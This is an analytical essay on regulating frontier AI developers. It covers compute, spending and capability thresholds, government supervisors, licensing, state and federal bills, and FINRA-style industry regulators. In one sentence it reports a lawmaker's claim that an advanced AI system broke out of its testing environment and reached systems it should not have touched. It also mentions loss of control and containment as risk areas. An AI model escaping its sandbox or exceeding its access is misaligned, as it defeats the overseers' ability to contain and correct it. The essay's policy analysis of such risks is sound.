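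The main argument for regulating developers rather than individual models is that many of the risks don't come from any single model, so a rule about individual models would miss them. A spy might steal the design of a powerful algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A developer might also own a very capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has such knowledge, and the two could be dangerous together. Company accounts are also easier to understand than FLOP totals.

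One argument for supervising AI developers as whole companies is that they resemble banks. Regulators supervise a bank as a whole because a failure in its processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Drug regulators approve products one at a time, since what a manufacturer does after shipping a drug rarely makes it more dangerous. A widely used AI system is more like the bank's product because its developer keeps changing it and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse it.

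Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models, so a law that requires a report for each new one has to specify how much change makes a model new. A company-level rule can require reports at regular intervals and before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whether or not the developer calls the result a new model.

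A developer could try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that any such attempt would be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier. California's law counts affiliates' revenue to prevent this kind of avoidance. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also counts development spending regardless of how a company records it in its accounts.

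A more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities could spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their trigger might then be inadequate, though they think it would still be needed for the largest developers. They admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier.

Anthropic (2026) combined compute with company size in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOPs and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A laboratory with no sales could qualify through its spending, but a company below both financial thresholds would be exempt whatever it trained. Anthropic accepts that a capability threshold may make sense as the compute needed for dangerous models falls,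 and would have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year.

### Three invented developers

Suppose a large laboratory earns $20 billion a year from AI, spends $15 billion a year on AI research, and trains its best model with 4 × 10^26 FLOPs. A newcomer earns $30 million, spends $300 million, and trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOPs that is just as good at attacking software.

A security firm downloads an open-weight model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOPs, then uses another 10^24 FLOPs to fine-tune it to find and exploit vulnerabilities. The firm earns $800 million a year, including $60 million from AI, and spends $100 million on AI research.

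| Trigger | Large laboratory | Efficient newcomer | Security firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 FLOPs (EU) | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Compute above 10^26 FLOPs (California, New York) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Measured cyber or weapons-related capability | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| More than $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
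| Compute above 10^25 FLOPs, plus high AI revenue or spending | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would cover the newcomer, but one of 10^26 would not. If the newcomer trained its model five times more efficiently, using only 8 × 10^24 FLOPs, the EU could cover it only by designating the model. No trigger that includes company size covers the newcomer. A capability test would, but only once the model was at least partly trained, and perhaps only after release.

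Whether the security firm is covered depends on the wording of the rule. California counts the original training run towards a model's total, but a frontier developer must itself have used more than 10^26 operations, or intend to, and this firm used 10^24. The July FRONTIER Act leaves out the words that make this clear, so a regulator might argue that the firm had trained a frontier model. In the EU, the firm would have to add more than a third of the original compute, about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOPs, to be covered. Its model would easily meet a capability test, but Google proposes covering companies that "have developed" a frontier model, and the firm could argue that it had only modified one.

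The newcomer is the best argument for letting the supervisor designate individual developers. The EU has this power. Thomas would allow designation case by case, but describes it as a way to deal with entrants "plainly structured to evade the rules", which would not include an honest company that had become efficient. An early draft of California's SB 53 required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, but covering them would still have required a new law. The legislature dropped this requirement from the enacted version, noting only that more legislation may be needed.

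Under the July FRONTIER Act, the regulator would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking account of gains in algorithmic efficiency. It could only raise them, even though efficiency gains are a reason to lower a compute threshold, because they let developers reach the same capability with fewer FLOPs. An earlier bill would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but it would have needed Congress's approval, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

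A better design would probably combine the triggers. High compute or high spending would each bring a developer under some light initial duties, and the supervisor could add other developers after testing their models. That would cover the newcomer without requiring the supervisor to test everyone. The supervisor would still need a way to hear about the newcomer, from published results, customers or rivals.

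### Foreign and open-weight models

Compute and capability thresholds do not depend on a developer's nationality. Hassabis would apply the frontier class to models from any country, whether open or closed. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the state's law covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. Enforcement is difficult because a foreign company with no American office can ignore an American supervisor, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot take back the copies.

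Thomas would therefore regulate the American companies that offer foreign models to customers. Cloud hosts, resellers and other deployers could not offer a closed foreign model until the industry regulator had certified that their US version met its rules. Foreign developers would have no votes or board seats in that regulator. Thomas notes that foreign companies already list on American stock exchanges under rules they had no part in writing, and that foreign nationals could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive cyber and biological tests.

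The developer of an open-weight model has little incentive to apply for approval, so the cost would again fall on the deployer. The government supervisor could spare each deployer from repeating the same tests by testing open models at public expense and keeping a registry of those it had cleared. If a model failed, someone could resubmit it with a proposed fix at their own expense. Deployers could use only registered models and would have to attest, under penalty, that they had not fine-tuned a model to weaken its safeguards or increase its dangerous capabilities.

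This scheme would cover the invented security firm, which most of the thresholds miss. The firm fine-tuned its model to exploit vulnerabilities, so it could not truthfully sign the attestation even if the base model were on the registry. Thomas describes no exception for defensive security work. The firm would presumably have to seek clearance for its own version. That seems right for such a model, but the process would be slow for a company that updates its model every week.

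American developers of open models are easier to regulate. Under California's law, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so publishing a frontier model's weights counts as deployment. The July FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in deployment significant enough to require a new risk assessment. Requiring one before release is sensible because the developer can't recall the weights afterwards.

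No scheme of this kind reaches everyone. Thomas concedes that blocking access will not stop a determined user. He expects regulation to work better for businesses than for individuals, and argues that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. He is probably right about the use, but someone planning a biological attack has no reason to go through a certified provider when they can download the weights and run the model privately, or use it from another country. The registry also has a technical weakness, because the supervisor would test a model as published and a user can later remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it.

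If dangerous capabilities spread this widely, governments could try to restrict possession of powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would threaten personal liberty and doubt it would work without close international coordination. They put more weight on making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models to defend it.

For the longer term, Google describes agreements under which other countries would automatically accept models that FARO had verified. Thomas reads these as reciprocal, with each country testing its own companies' models and recognising the others' approvals. Foreign developers would then be overseen by their own governments, which are best able to compel them. But the United States would have to trust, for example, a Chinese approval of a Chinese model, and people everywhere could still download open models from countries that stayed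 out.

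## A government supervisor for the largest systems

The most direct way to oversee the developers a law covers is through a government supervisor whose staff can inspect a company and decide how to respond to what they find. American proposals range from an agency that could test models but not stop their release to one whose permission a company would need before a large training run. Enacted state laws give officials less power than any of these proposals, while the EU's law gives them considerable power.

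### Supervision as a method

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Wills defines supervision by two powers, both taken from the supervision of banks. Supervisors can gather unpublished information about a company without first opening an investigation, by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings and interviewing employees. They also have discretion over how to respond, and might give informal advice, require a change in the company's practices, delay a product or move to formal enforcement.

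The usual alternatives to a supervisor are fixed rules and liability. Suppose a rule requires developers to test whether a model's written answers would help someone grow a dangerous virus. A developer then connects its model to laboratory robots. The model still passes the test, but the danger now comes from what it can do with the equipment. Legislators would have to amend the rule to cover this. A court could make the developer pay damages, but only after an outbreak, and only if the victims could trace it to the model and the developer had enough money. A supervisor who had read the developer's plans could ask for a new test before anyone switched the robots on.

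With fixed rules, though, a company knows in advance what it must do, and officials can't easily favour its rivals. Liability has the advantage of not requiring anyone in government to foresee the danger. Wills concedes that supervision can leave companies unsure how to comply.

He favours supervision because frontier AI changes quickly, so detailed rules soon go out of date, and because its most serious risks are still speculative, so strict rules might sacrifice benefits without preventing any harm. A supervisor could start by collecting regular reports from developers and spreading good safety practices among them. It would use harsher powers only if evidence of danger appeared. It would also learn about models that developers use internally and haven't announced.

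Wills points out that governments already supervise aviation, nuclear power and drugs, where companies also know more than officials do. But aviation inspectors can draw on decades of accident reports and well-tested engineering standards. A frontier AI supervisor would have few accidents to study and, as the dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak showed, no agreed scale for the severity of a flaw. For now, the supervisor's power to gather information is probably worth more than its discretion, because officials have so little to base their judgement on.

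### Pay, capture and political control

A supervisor needs people who can tell a sound safety test from a poor one, and AI companies want to hire the same people. Wills hopes that a public mission and real decision-making authority will make up for lower salaries. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes competitive pay, temporary posts for outside researchers, and flexible hiring rules like those of CHIPS for America, the federal semiconductor programme.

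Tours of duty would bring in current knowledge, but an official who expects to return to a developer in two years has a reason not to antagonise it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants to restrict such moves and rotate the government's examination teams. Those restrictions would make the jobs harder to fill, because they would keep supervisors from taking their best-paid next job. Higher pay looks like the better remedy, and the government could afford it because supervising a handful of developers requires only a small staff.

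Even honest and well-paid supervisors can become too deferential to the industry they oversee, which Wills calls a weak form of regulatory capture. The small number of developers makes this more likely, because the supervisor would depend on the same few companies for its data and often for an explanation of what the data mean. It could resist capture more easily if it could run its own tests. Holding several rivals' secrets in one place would also make the supervisor an attractive target for hackers.

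People across the political spectrum worry about political control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* share the industry's complaint that voluntary testing has become licensing in practice. The James Madison Institute warns that if a developer needs the executive's approval to earn revenue, officials can demand concessions in return. They might start with reasonable safety demands and end up dictating what a model may say.

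These criticisms apply less to supervision as Wills describes it. In June, officials had discretion but no published criteria and no statute written for the purpose. Wills's supervisor would get its powers from legislation, which could also limit them. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit system without authority from Congress. The administration didn't need a permit system, because OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

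The July text of the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on frontier developers, tries to prevent this kind of informal pressure. Officials, including the president, could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's own emergency procedure. A developer could sue over any other restriction on those grounds. But the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, would make the final decision, and could ignore the advice of the department's AI security chief after consulting them as required. OpenAI also proposes that the head of the testing agency report to a cabinet member. Under either plan, a president who wanted to favour one developer would have a fairly short chain of command to work through, and the courts would be the main protection.

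### Testing without a veto

OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June 2026, the day the president signed his order. The company calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt nationally what California, New York and Illinois had already worked out. Developers would evaluate severe risks, publish safety frameworks, hire independent auditors every year, report serious incidents and protect their model weights from theft.

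The blueprint would give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, a permanent role. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI would test each model together with its safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model and then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI does not propose how many days CAISI should have.

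This plan gives the government information but very little discretion. The deadline protects developers from an agency too short-staffed to finish its work, but it also means Congress could make the mandatory evaluation largely meaningless by underfunding CAISI. The law would need to pause the deadline when the developer causes the delay, for instance by providing access late, but the blueprint does not say so.

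Publishing the findings would put some pressure on developers. A company that ignored a public warning would worry its customers, and because OpenAI opposes blanket protection from liability, the warning could also become evidence in a lawsuit. That pressure might be enough for a moderate risk, but it would do little about a model that could cause severe harm within days of release, or about a company convinced it would lose the market by waiting. OpenAI writes that no single company should decide the pace of AI, yet under its plan each company would still decide when to release its own models. OpenAI would presumably answer that elected officials would use CAISI's findings to write stronger rules, but that would take time.

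An evaluation before release also comes too late for dangers inside the company. OpenAI would have outside organisations certified by CAISI assess these dangers periodically. Their first priorities would include powerful models in internal use and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.

The duty to report incidents is narrower, because OpenAI's blueprint limits it to "deployed models". In July, Representative Erin Houchin said that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it should never have touched, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The blueprint might not cover such an event if the model had not yet been released. The July FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours of any loss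 of control over a frontier model, released or not.

### A regulator that sets the standard

ARI wants the government to decide how safe is safe enough. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOPs and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework covering five areas:

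- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- offensive cyber capability;
- automated AI research;
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence campaigns;
- autonomy, including loss of control.

For each area, the framework would explain how the developer tests for the risk, why those tests are good enough and what results would require the developer to act. A regulator would set minimum standards for all the frameworks and update those standards on a fixed cycle, drawing on company practice, CAISI's analysis and independent research. The regulator could require more than any developer currently does.

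Government examiners would assess whether a developer follows its framework and, separately, whether the framework is adequate. State laws tend to combine these two questions. ARI would eventually let accredited private firms help check compliance, but would always leave judgments of adequacy to the government. A permanent team would examine each company, like the Federal Reserve teams that supervise the largest banks.

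Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI had taken over their own research, and would report any major change within four business days. ARI borrowed this schedule from the reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The main figures would be ones an examiner can check, such as the share of compute used for autonomous research and the share of the results that a human reviews. These reports would help with a basic weakness of the plan, whose fixed cycle for updating standards could fall behind if AI research speeds up sharply.

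ARI's standards could only become stricter. This rule aims to stop developers from weakening their commitments when a rival pulls ahead, as they can under self-regulation. But it could also leave the regulator stuck with a bad standard. ARI would allow changes to technical requirements as long as the public's "safety margins" did not shrink, but there is no settled way to measure those margins. A cautious regulator might therefore keep a useless test even if a developer argued that it added nothing to safety.

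The plan has several checks on the regulator. Emergency orders to halt a model's development or use would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court, and the whole regime would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Passing an examination would not protect a developer from lawsuits, which seems sensible because examiners will miss things.

### Licensing

Under a licence, the developer may not act until the government agrees, and its business stops if the government withdraws its consent. Wills's version of supervision comes close to licensing. A law would forbid training above a compute threshold unless the developer submits to supervision, and supervisors could revoke a licence in extreme cases.

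Under the registration rules in the July FRONTIER Act, a large frontier developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. It would owe $10,000 for each day it failed to do so. The statement mainly covers the company's owners, offices and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to reject an accurate statement over concerns about a model's safety.

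Congress has considered stronger measures. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain chips and rented computing power. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that Reuters had reported. Senate negotiators wanted to place a duty of care on AI companies, which would legally oblige them to take reasonable steps against harm, and to let the government block unsafe models. The power to block a release is narrower than the power to license training, because the developer can still build the model and may already be using it internally.

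Licensing makes developers prove that a model is safe while there is still time to prevent harm, which makes sense if a single mistake could be catastrophic. But nobody knows how to prove that a model is safe, so officials would either refuse nearly everything or approve models on weak evidence. Large companies with experienced legal teams would cope best in either case.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects model algorithms but not weights. It also classifies limits on open model releases and on access through programming interfaces as prior restraints. These are government orders that stop speech before it happens, and courts rarely accept them. A licence to run a very large computation might be easier to defend than a licence to publish its results.

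NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the June order, despite its disclaimer, creates a government benchmark for detecting when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a licensing regime would need.

### The laws already passed

The EU's AI Act comes closest to supervision as Wills defines it. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by simulating attacks, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The AI Office, which enforces these duties for the European Commission, can demand documents and run its own evaluation of a model if the documents are not enough. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But developers don't need its permission to train or release a model.

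The three American state laws rely much more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own commitments, but it cannot order the developer to make better ones. ARI's minimum standards would fill this gap.

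New York's RAISE Act shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, so New York is the state best placed to develop supervision in Wills's sense. Illinois's SB 315 adds a mandatory third-party safety audit.

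The penalties differ enormously. If the large laboratory from the earlier example had no turnover beyond its $20 billion a year from AI, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million. California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million, or about 26 minutes of the company's revenue. The July FRONTIER Act has the same $1 million maximum but counts each day as a separate violation, so a breach that lasted a year could cost $365 million. A state penalty might still embarrass a company, but it would hardly affect a decision whether to delay a valuable model.

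Governments have made little visible use of these powers so far. The clearest use is the AI Office's requests for information in August. New York's attorney general cannot yet enforce the RAISE Act because it is not in effect.

### Congress and the states

A federal law could replace much of this state legislation. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have pre-empted, or overridden, state laws on the development of AI models for three years. According to ArcaMax, states could have kept their laws on how people use and deploy AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced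 AI.

The draft then split into separate bills. The House science committee advanced Obernolte's measure to put CAISI into law on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors introduced on 23 July. The plans now treat state law in quite different ways:

| Plan | State laws that would give way | For how long |
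|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | New duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | No end date |
| OpenAI | Laws on the same frontier safety risks | No end date proposed |
| ARI | None; meeting an equally protective federal rule also satisfies the state's | Nine years, unless Congress renews the regime |

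The FRONTIER Act bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", but does not define what "new" is measured against. A court might decide that the word covers only duties that go beyond the federal ones, or only those that states create after the act passes. California's existing law would survive under the second reading. States would keep a role either way, because their attorneys general could choose to receive developers' incident reports and sue to enforce the federal rules.

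Pre-emption makes more sense when the federal regime is strong. Developers reasonably object to answering to several states over the same model, and a state cannot match the federal government's classified knowledge of weapons. But if Congress overrode the state laws and then underfunded the federal supervisor, developers could end up with less oversight than they have now. ARI's approach avoids this risk but involves some duplication. The three-year limit in the June draft was a reasonable compromise because it would have forced Congress to review the results.

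None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that in August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) announced a bipartisan appeal to House leaders on 16 September. But the day before, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had reported that there was no consensus and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

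Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but to enact a law they will still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

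## An industry-funded regulator under government oversight

Several plans from the summer of 2026 would give detailed supervision to an industry-funded private body. Such a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) writes and enforces binding rules for its industry, while a government agency approves the rules and can overrule its decisions. Google, Hassabis and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have backed versions of the idea for frontier AI, but no version had become law by early December 2026. The United States already relies on SROs in finance and electricity.

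### How FINRA and NERC work

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms, which buy and sell securities for customers, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Firms must join FINRA to trade, and more than 3,000 have, according to Thomas's *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). Industry fees cover FINRA's $1.3 billion budget.

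FINRA drafts its own rules, but major revisions require public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. FINRA also examines its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, order it to compensate customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

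The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the power grid, including how far utilities must cut back trees near high-voltage lines. Congress made such standards mandatory in 2005, two years after a blackout left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. The standards bind every company that owns, operates or uses the high-voltage grid, whether or not it is a member of NERC. Electricity customers ultimately pay for this regulation through charges on their utilities.

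The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves NERC's standards and budget. NERC and its regional partners check compliance and set penalties, which a company can challenge before FERC and then in court.

The SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules itself. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular matter and can send back a poor one, but it cannot write its own. Thomas notes that FERC cannot impose any consequence for an inadequate response, so an industry that disliked a proposed standard could stall for a long time.

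### The plans of summer 2026

In its June paper, Google names FINRA and NERC as models for its Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, or FARO. It also names the American Medical Association, which fits less well because it is a voluntary association and the states license doctors. Google argues mainly that a FARO would be fast and expert, since it could pay market salaries, employ staff with security clearances, and revise its standards as research advanced. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework.

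The paper covers enforcement in much less detail. It doesn't specify how many board seats industry would hold, what penalties the FARO could impose or how a developer could appeal.

Hassabis published his essay on 14 July and wants the new standards body running before the end of the year. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily for review "up to 30 days before release". Once the review had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass it before deployment in the United States. Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if necessary, which would be a lot of power for an industry-funded organisation.

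Because "up to" sets a maximum, a developer could submit a model two days before release and still comply. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes the plan as asking for at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger commitment. Hassabis also doesn't say who would decide that the tests had proved effective, or by when. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but called for independent audits and a precise roadmap to a mandatory system. Such a roadmap seems essential, because companies comfortable with a voluntary scheme have little reason to ask for a compulsory one.

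Hassabis's rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called his proposal thoughtful. Even David Sacks, the presidential adviser who usually opposes AI regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation.

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped to develop a similar plan. The new regulator would report to the SEC, according to the story, which Claims Journal ran as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-assisted hacking, would set safety standards jointly with the AI companies. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, but the president had not yet seen it. Nobody had explained publicly how the regulator would be funded, what tests it would use or what exactly the SEC would do.

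The SEC is a questionable choice of supervisor. Thomas grants that it has unmatched experience with SROs, but it lacks the technical staff and clearances to judge cyber or biological threats. He would split CAISI and build the supervisor around the part that evaluates models. Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to oversee SROs, but Congress can give the job to another agency, as it did with FERC for electricity.

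| | Google | Hassabis | Bessent plan | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal, not named | SEC | New agency built from part of CAISI |
| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry | Not known | Levy on compute providers |
| Board | Independent directors and industry | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not known | Independent majority of two or three |
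| Before release | Developer attests that it followed its framework | Voluntary review, later a compulsory test | Not known | Compulsory tests, also for internal models |

### What became of the Bessent plan

The plan had apparently not been dropped by 3 September, when the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) described the administration as "reportedly considering" a FINRA-style body. By the start of October there was a new AI accord, which relied on voluntary self-regulation. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objected that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that it would need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed.

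An SRO would have provided both. It is unclear whether the accord replaced the Bessent plan or just came before it. By early December, there was no public sign of the SEC-supervised regulator, and Congress had passed no law to create one.

Thomas had suggested a stronger stopgap, in which the president could use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The resulting body would write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and federal agencies would buy AI only from companies that followed them. That would put some commercial pressure on developers, but Congress would still have to pass a law to make membership compulsory.

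### One rule, from request to appeal

Only Thomas's design is detailed enough to show how a rule would move through the whole system. Suppose the supervisor learns that developers are connecting models to laboratory robots, as in the earlier example, and wants them to repeat their biological safety tests first.

The supervisor asks the SRO for a rule on this subject, gives its reasons and takes public comments. The statute sets a deadline for the SRO's answer. The idea for a rule could also come from the industry. Each developer would designate safety officers, who would form a committee with direct access to the SRO's board. Thomas borrows this arrangement from NERC.

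The SRO's technical staff draft the rule with help from engineers on loan from the developers. Thomas expects good AI engineers to cost about $1 million a year each. The board votes on the draft but does not write rules.

The rule has no force until the supervisor approves it. The supervisor can send it back or, within limits set by the statute, edit it. If the SRO fails to respond adequately, the supervisor can impose its own rule. This combines FERC's power to request a standard with the SEC's power to write one. Thomas thinks the threat of an imposed rule is necessary because an SRO under no pressure would serve its own interests best by writing one set of rules and then stopping.

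In his April article, Thomas wanted the law to require a decision on major rules within months. Minor changes, such as a new test benchmark, could take effect immediately, though the agency could suspend them later. The SRO could replace an outdated virus test at once, but adding a new duty to test would take months.

Enforcement staff, who are separate from the people designing the tests, audit the developer's work from data selection to monitoring after release. They might find, for example, that a company has connected a model to its robots without repeating the tests.

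**Dispute.** The company replies that the rule doesn't apply because its robots handle only harmless yeast. The two sides first try to settle, perhaps by agreeing on a shorter set of tests. In the rare cases where they can't, the dispute goes to a formal hearing.

**Sanction and appeal.** The SRO can order extra tests or closer monitoring. The supervisor would normally handle major violations, for which it could suspend a released model or impose a large fine. It can also step in if the SRO does nothing. The company can appeal a formal decision to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court.

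Thomas does not say whether the company could keep its robots connected during the appeals. If the risk is severe, this could matter more than the final ruling. One option would be a short emergency suspension that the supervisor would have to confirm within days.

### The board and the levy

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Thomas proposes a similar balance, with independent governors outnumbering industry governors by two or three. Developers would jointly elect the industry governors, rather than each holding a seat as he had proposed in April, because elected governors are less able to push rules that favour a single firm.

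An independent candidate would need majorities of both the industry governors and the sitting independents. The supervisor could veto the successful candidate, but only the board could remove a sitting member. Thomas considers this the best available protection from political pressure, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

But the double majority lets industry block any candidate it expects to be tough. After a few rounds of appointments, people the developers are comfortable with could hold most of the independent seats. The first appointments would therefore matter a good deal. Either Congress would name the first independent governors in the statute, or a committee from industry, government, civil society and politics would choose them.

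In April, Thomas wanted developers to fund the SRO through fees, but by July he preferred a levy on compute providers, who would pass the cost on to their customers. If the SRO needed $300 million a year and a dozen developers shared the cost equally, each would pay $25 million, and a company that refused would put a twelfth of the budget at risk. A levy of 0.1% on $300 billion of compute spending would raise the same amount from many more customers, including those who run foreign and open-weight models on American servers. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum rate.

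The levy reduces the influence of a developer that only rents compute. It does less to reduce the influence of Google and Microsoft, which sell compute and also build models, because they would be among the largest contributors. The law would also have to apply the levy to the compute they supply to themselves, or they would have an advantage over developers that rent.

### Competing private bodies

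In April 2025 Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the proposal to regulate developers according to their spending, suggested a looser system called private governance. The government would certify several private bodies, and a developer could join one or none. Members would get protection from some lawsuits in return for following their body's rules. If one member's safety failure led the government to withdraw the body's certification, every member would lose that protection. This would give developers a reason to join a strict body and to watch one another.

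In the robot example, one body might require new tests before a connection, another might ban such connections, and a third might ignore them. The government would judge each body by its results rather than order it to write a rule, and this might mean waiting for an accident.

Competition has an advantage while nobody knows which safety tests work. Several bodies could try different methods, and a bad rule would affect only some developers rather than all of them, as it would under a single SRO. But developers might look for the most lenient body that could keep its certification. The collective punishment is so severe that officials might hesitate to use it, particularly if the body's members included several of the country's leading AI companies.

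Thomas objects that the proposal also allows specialised bodies with few members, who would face little pressure from peers. He would set a minimum size. With perhaps a dozen frontier developers, a minimum would leave room for only one or two bodies, so the system would come close to an SRO but without its public rulemaking.

Protection from lawsuits is also a weak reward where it matters most, in preventing catastrophes. Thomas points out that a developer could not pay the damages from a true catastrophe anyway, and so tends to ignore that liability in advance. Being shielded from it is therefore worth little. The protection would probably do more to encourage care about moderate harms.

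A California bill, SB 813, pending in April 2026, mixes the two approaches. A government commission would set standards and license "independent verification organizations", and companies approved by one of them would receive liability benefits. Participation would be voluntary, as in Ball's plan. Thomas criticises the bill for giving AI companies no direct role in writing the standards, though people worried about industry influence might see that as a strength.

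### Who pays and who decides

Critics of the SRO model can find much to cite in FINRA's record. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA labelled no high-risk firms "restricted" in the first year it could do so, according to SLCG Economic Consulting, which counted at least 13 that deserved the label. (SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it isn't neutral.) At a hearing in December 2023, a senior Republican criticised FINRA as both too powerful and too timid, according to InvestmentNews' *Bipartisan lawmakers bash Finra* (2023).

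In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) see a closer parallel in the credit-rating agencies. Two of the three had been senior AI officials at the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings later collapsed. The three acknowledge that FINRA's public governors outnumber those from industry, but warn of "composition drift", in which the public governors' own conflicts of interest gradually pull the board away from the public's priorities.

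The comparison with rating agencies applies only partly to an SRO. A bank that disliked one agency's ratings could go to another, which gave the agencies a direct reason to be generous, but a developer could not leave a single compulsory regulator. The comparison is a much stronger argument against Ball's competing bodies. An SRO could still become lenient, because its staff may hope for jobs at the companies it regulates and the engineers on loan to its committees will return to those companies.

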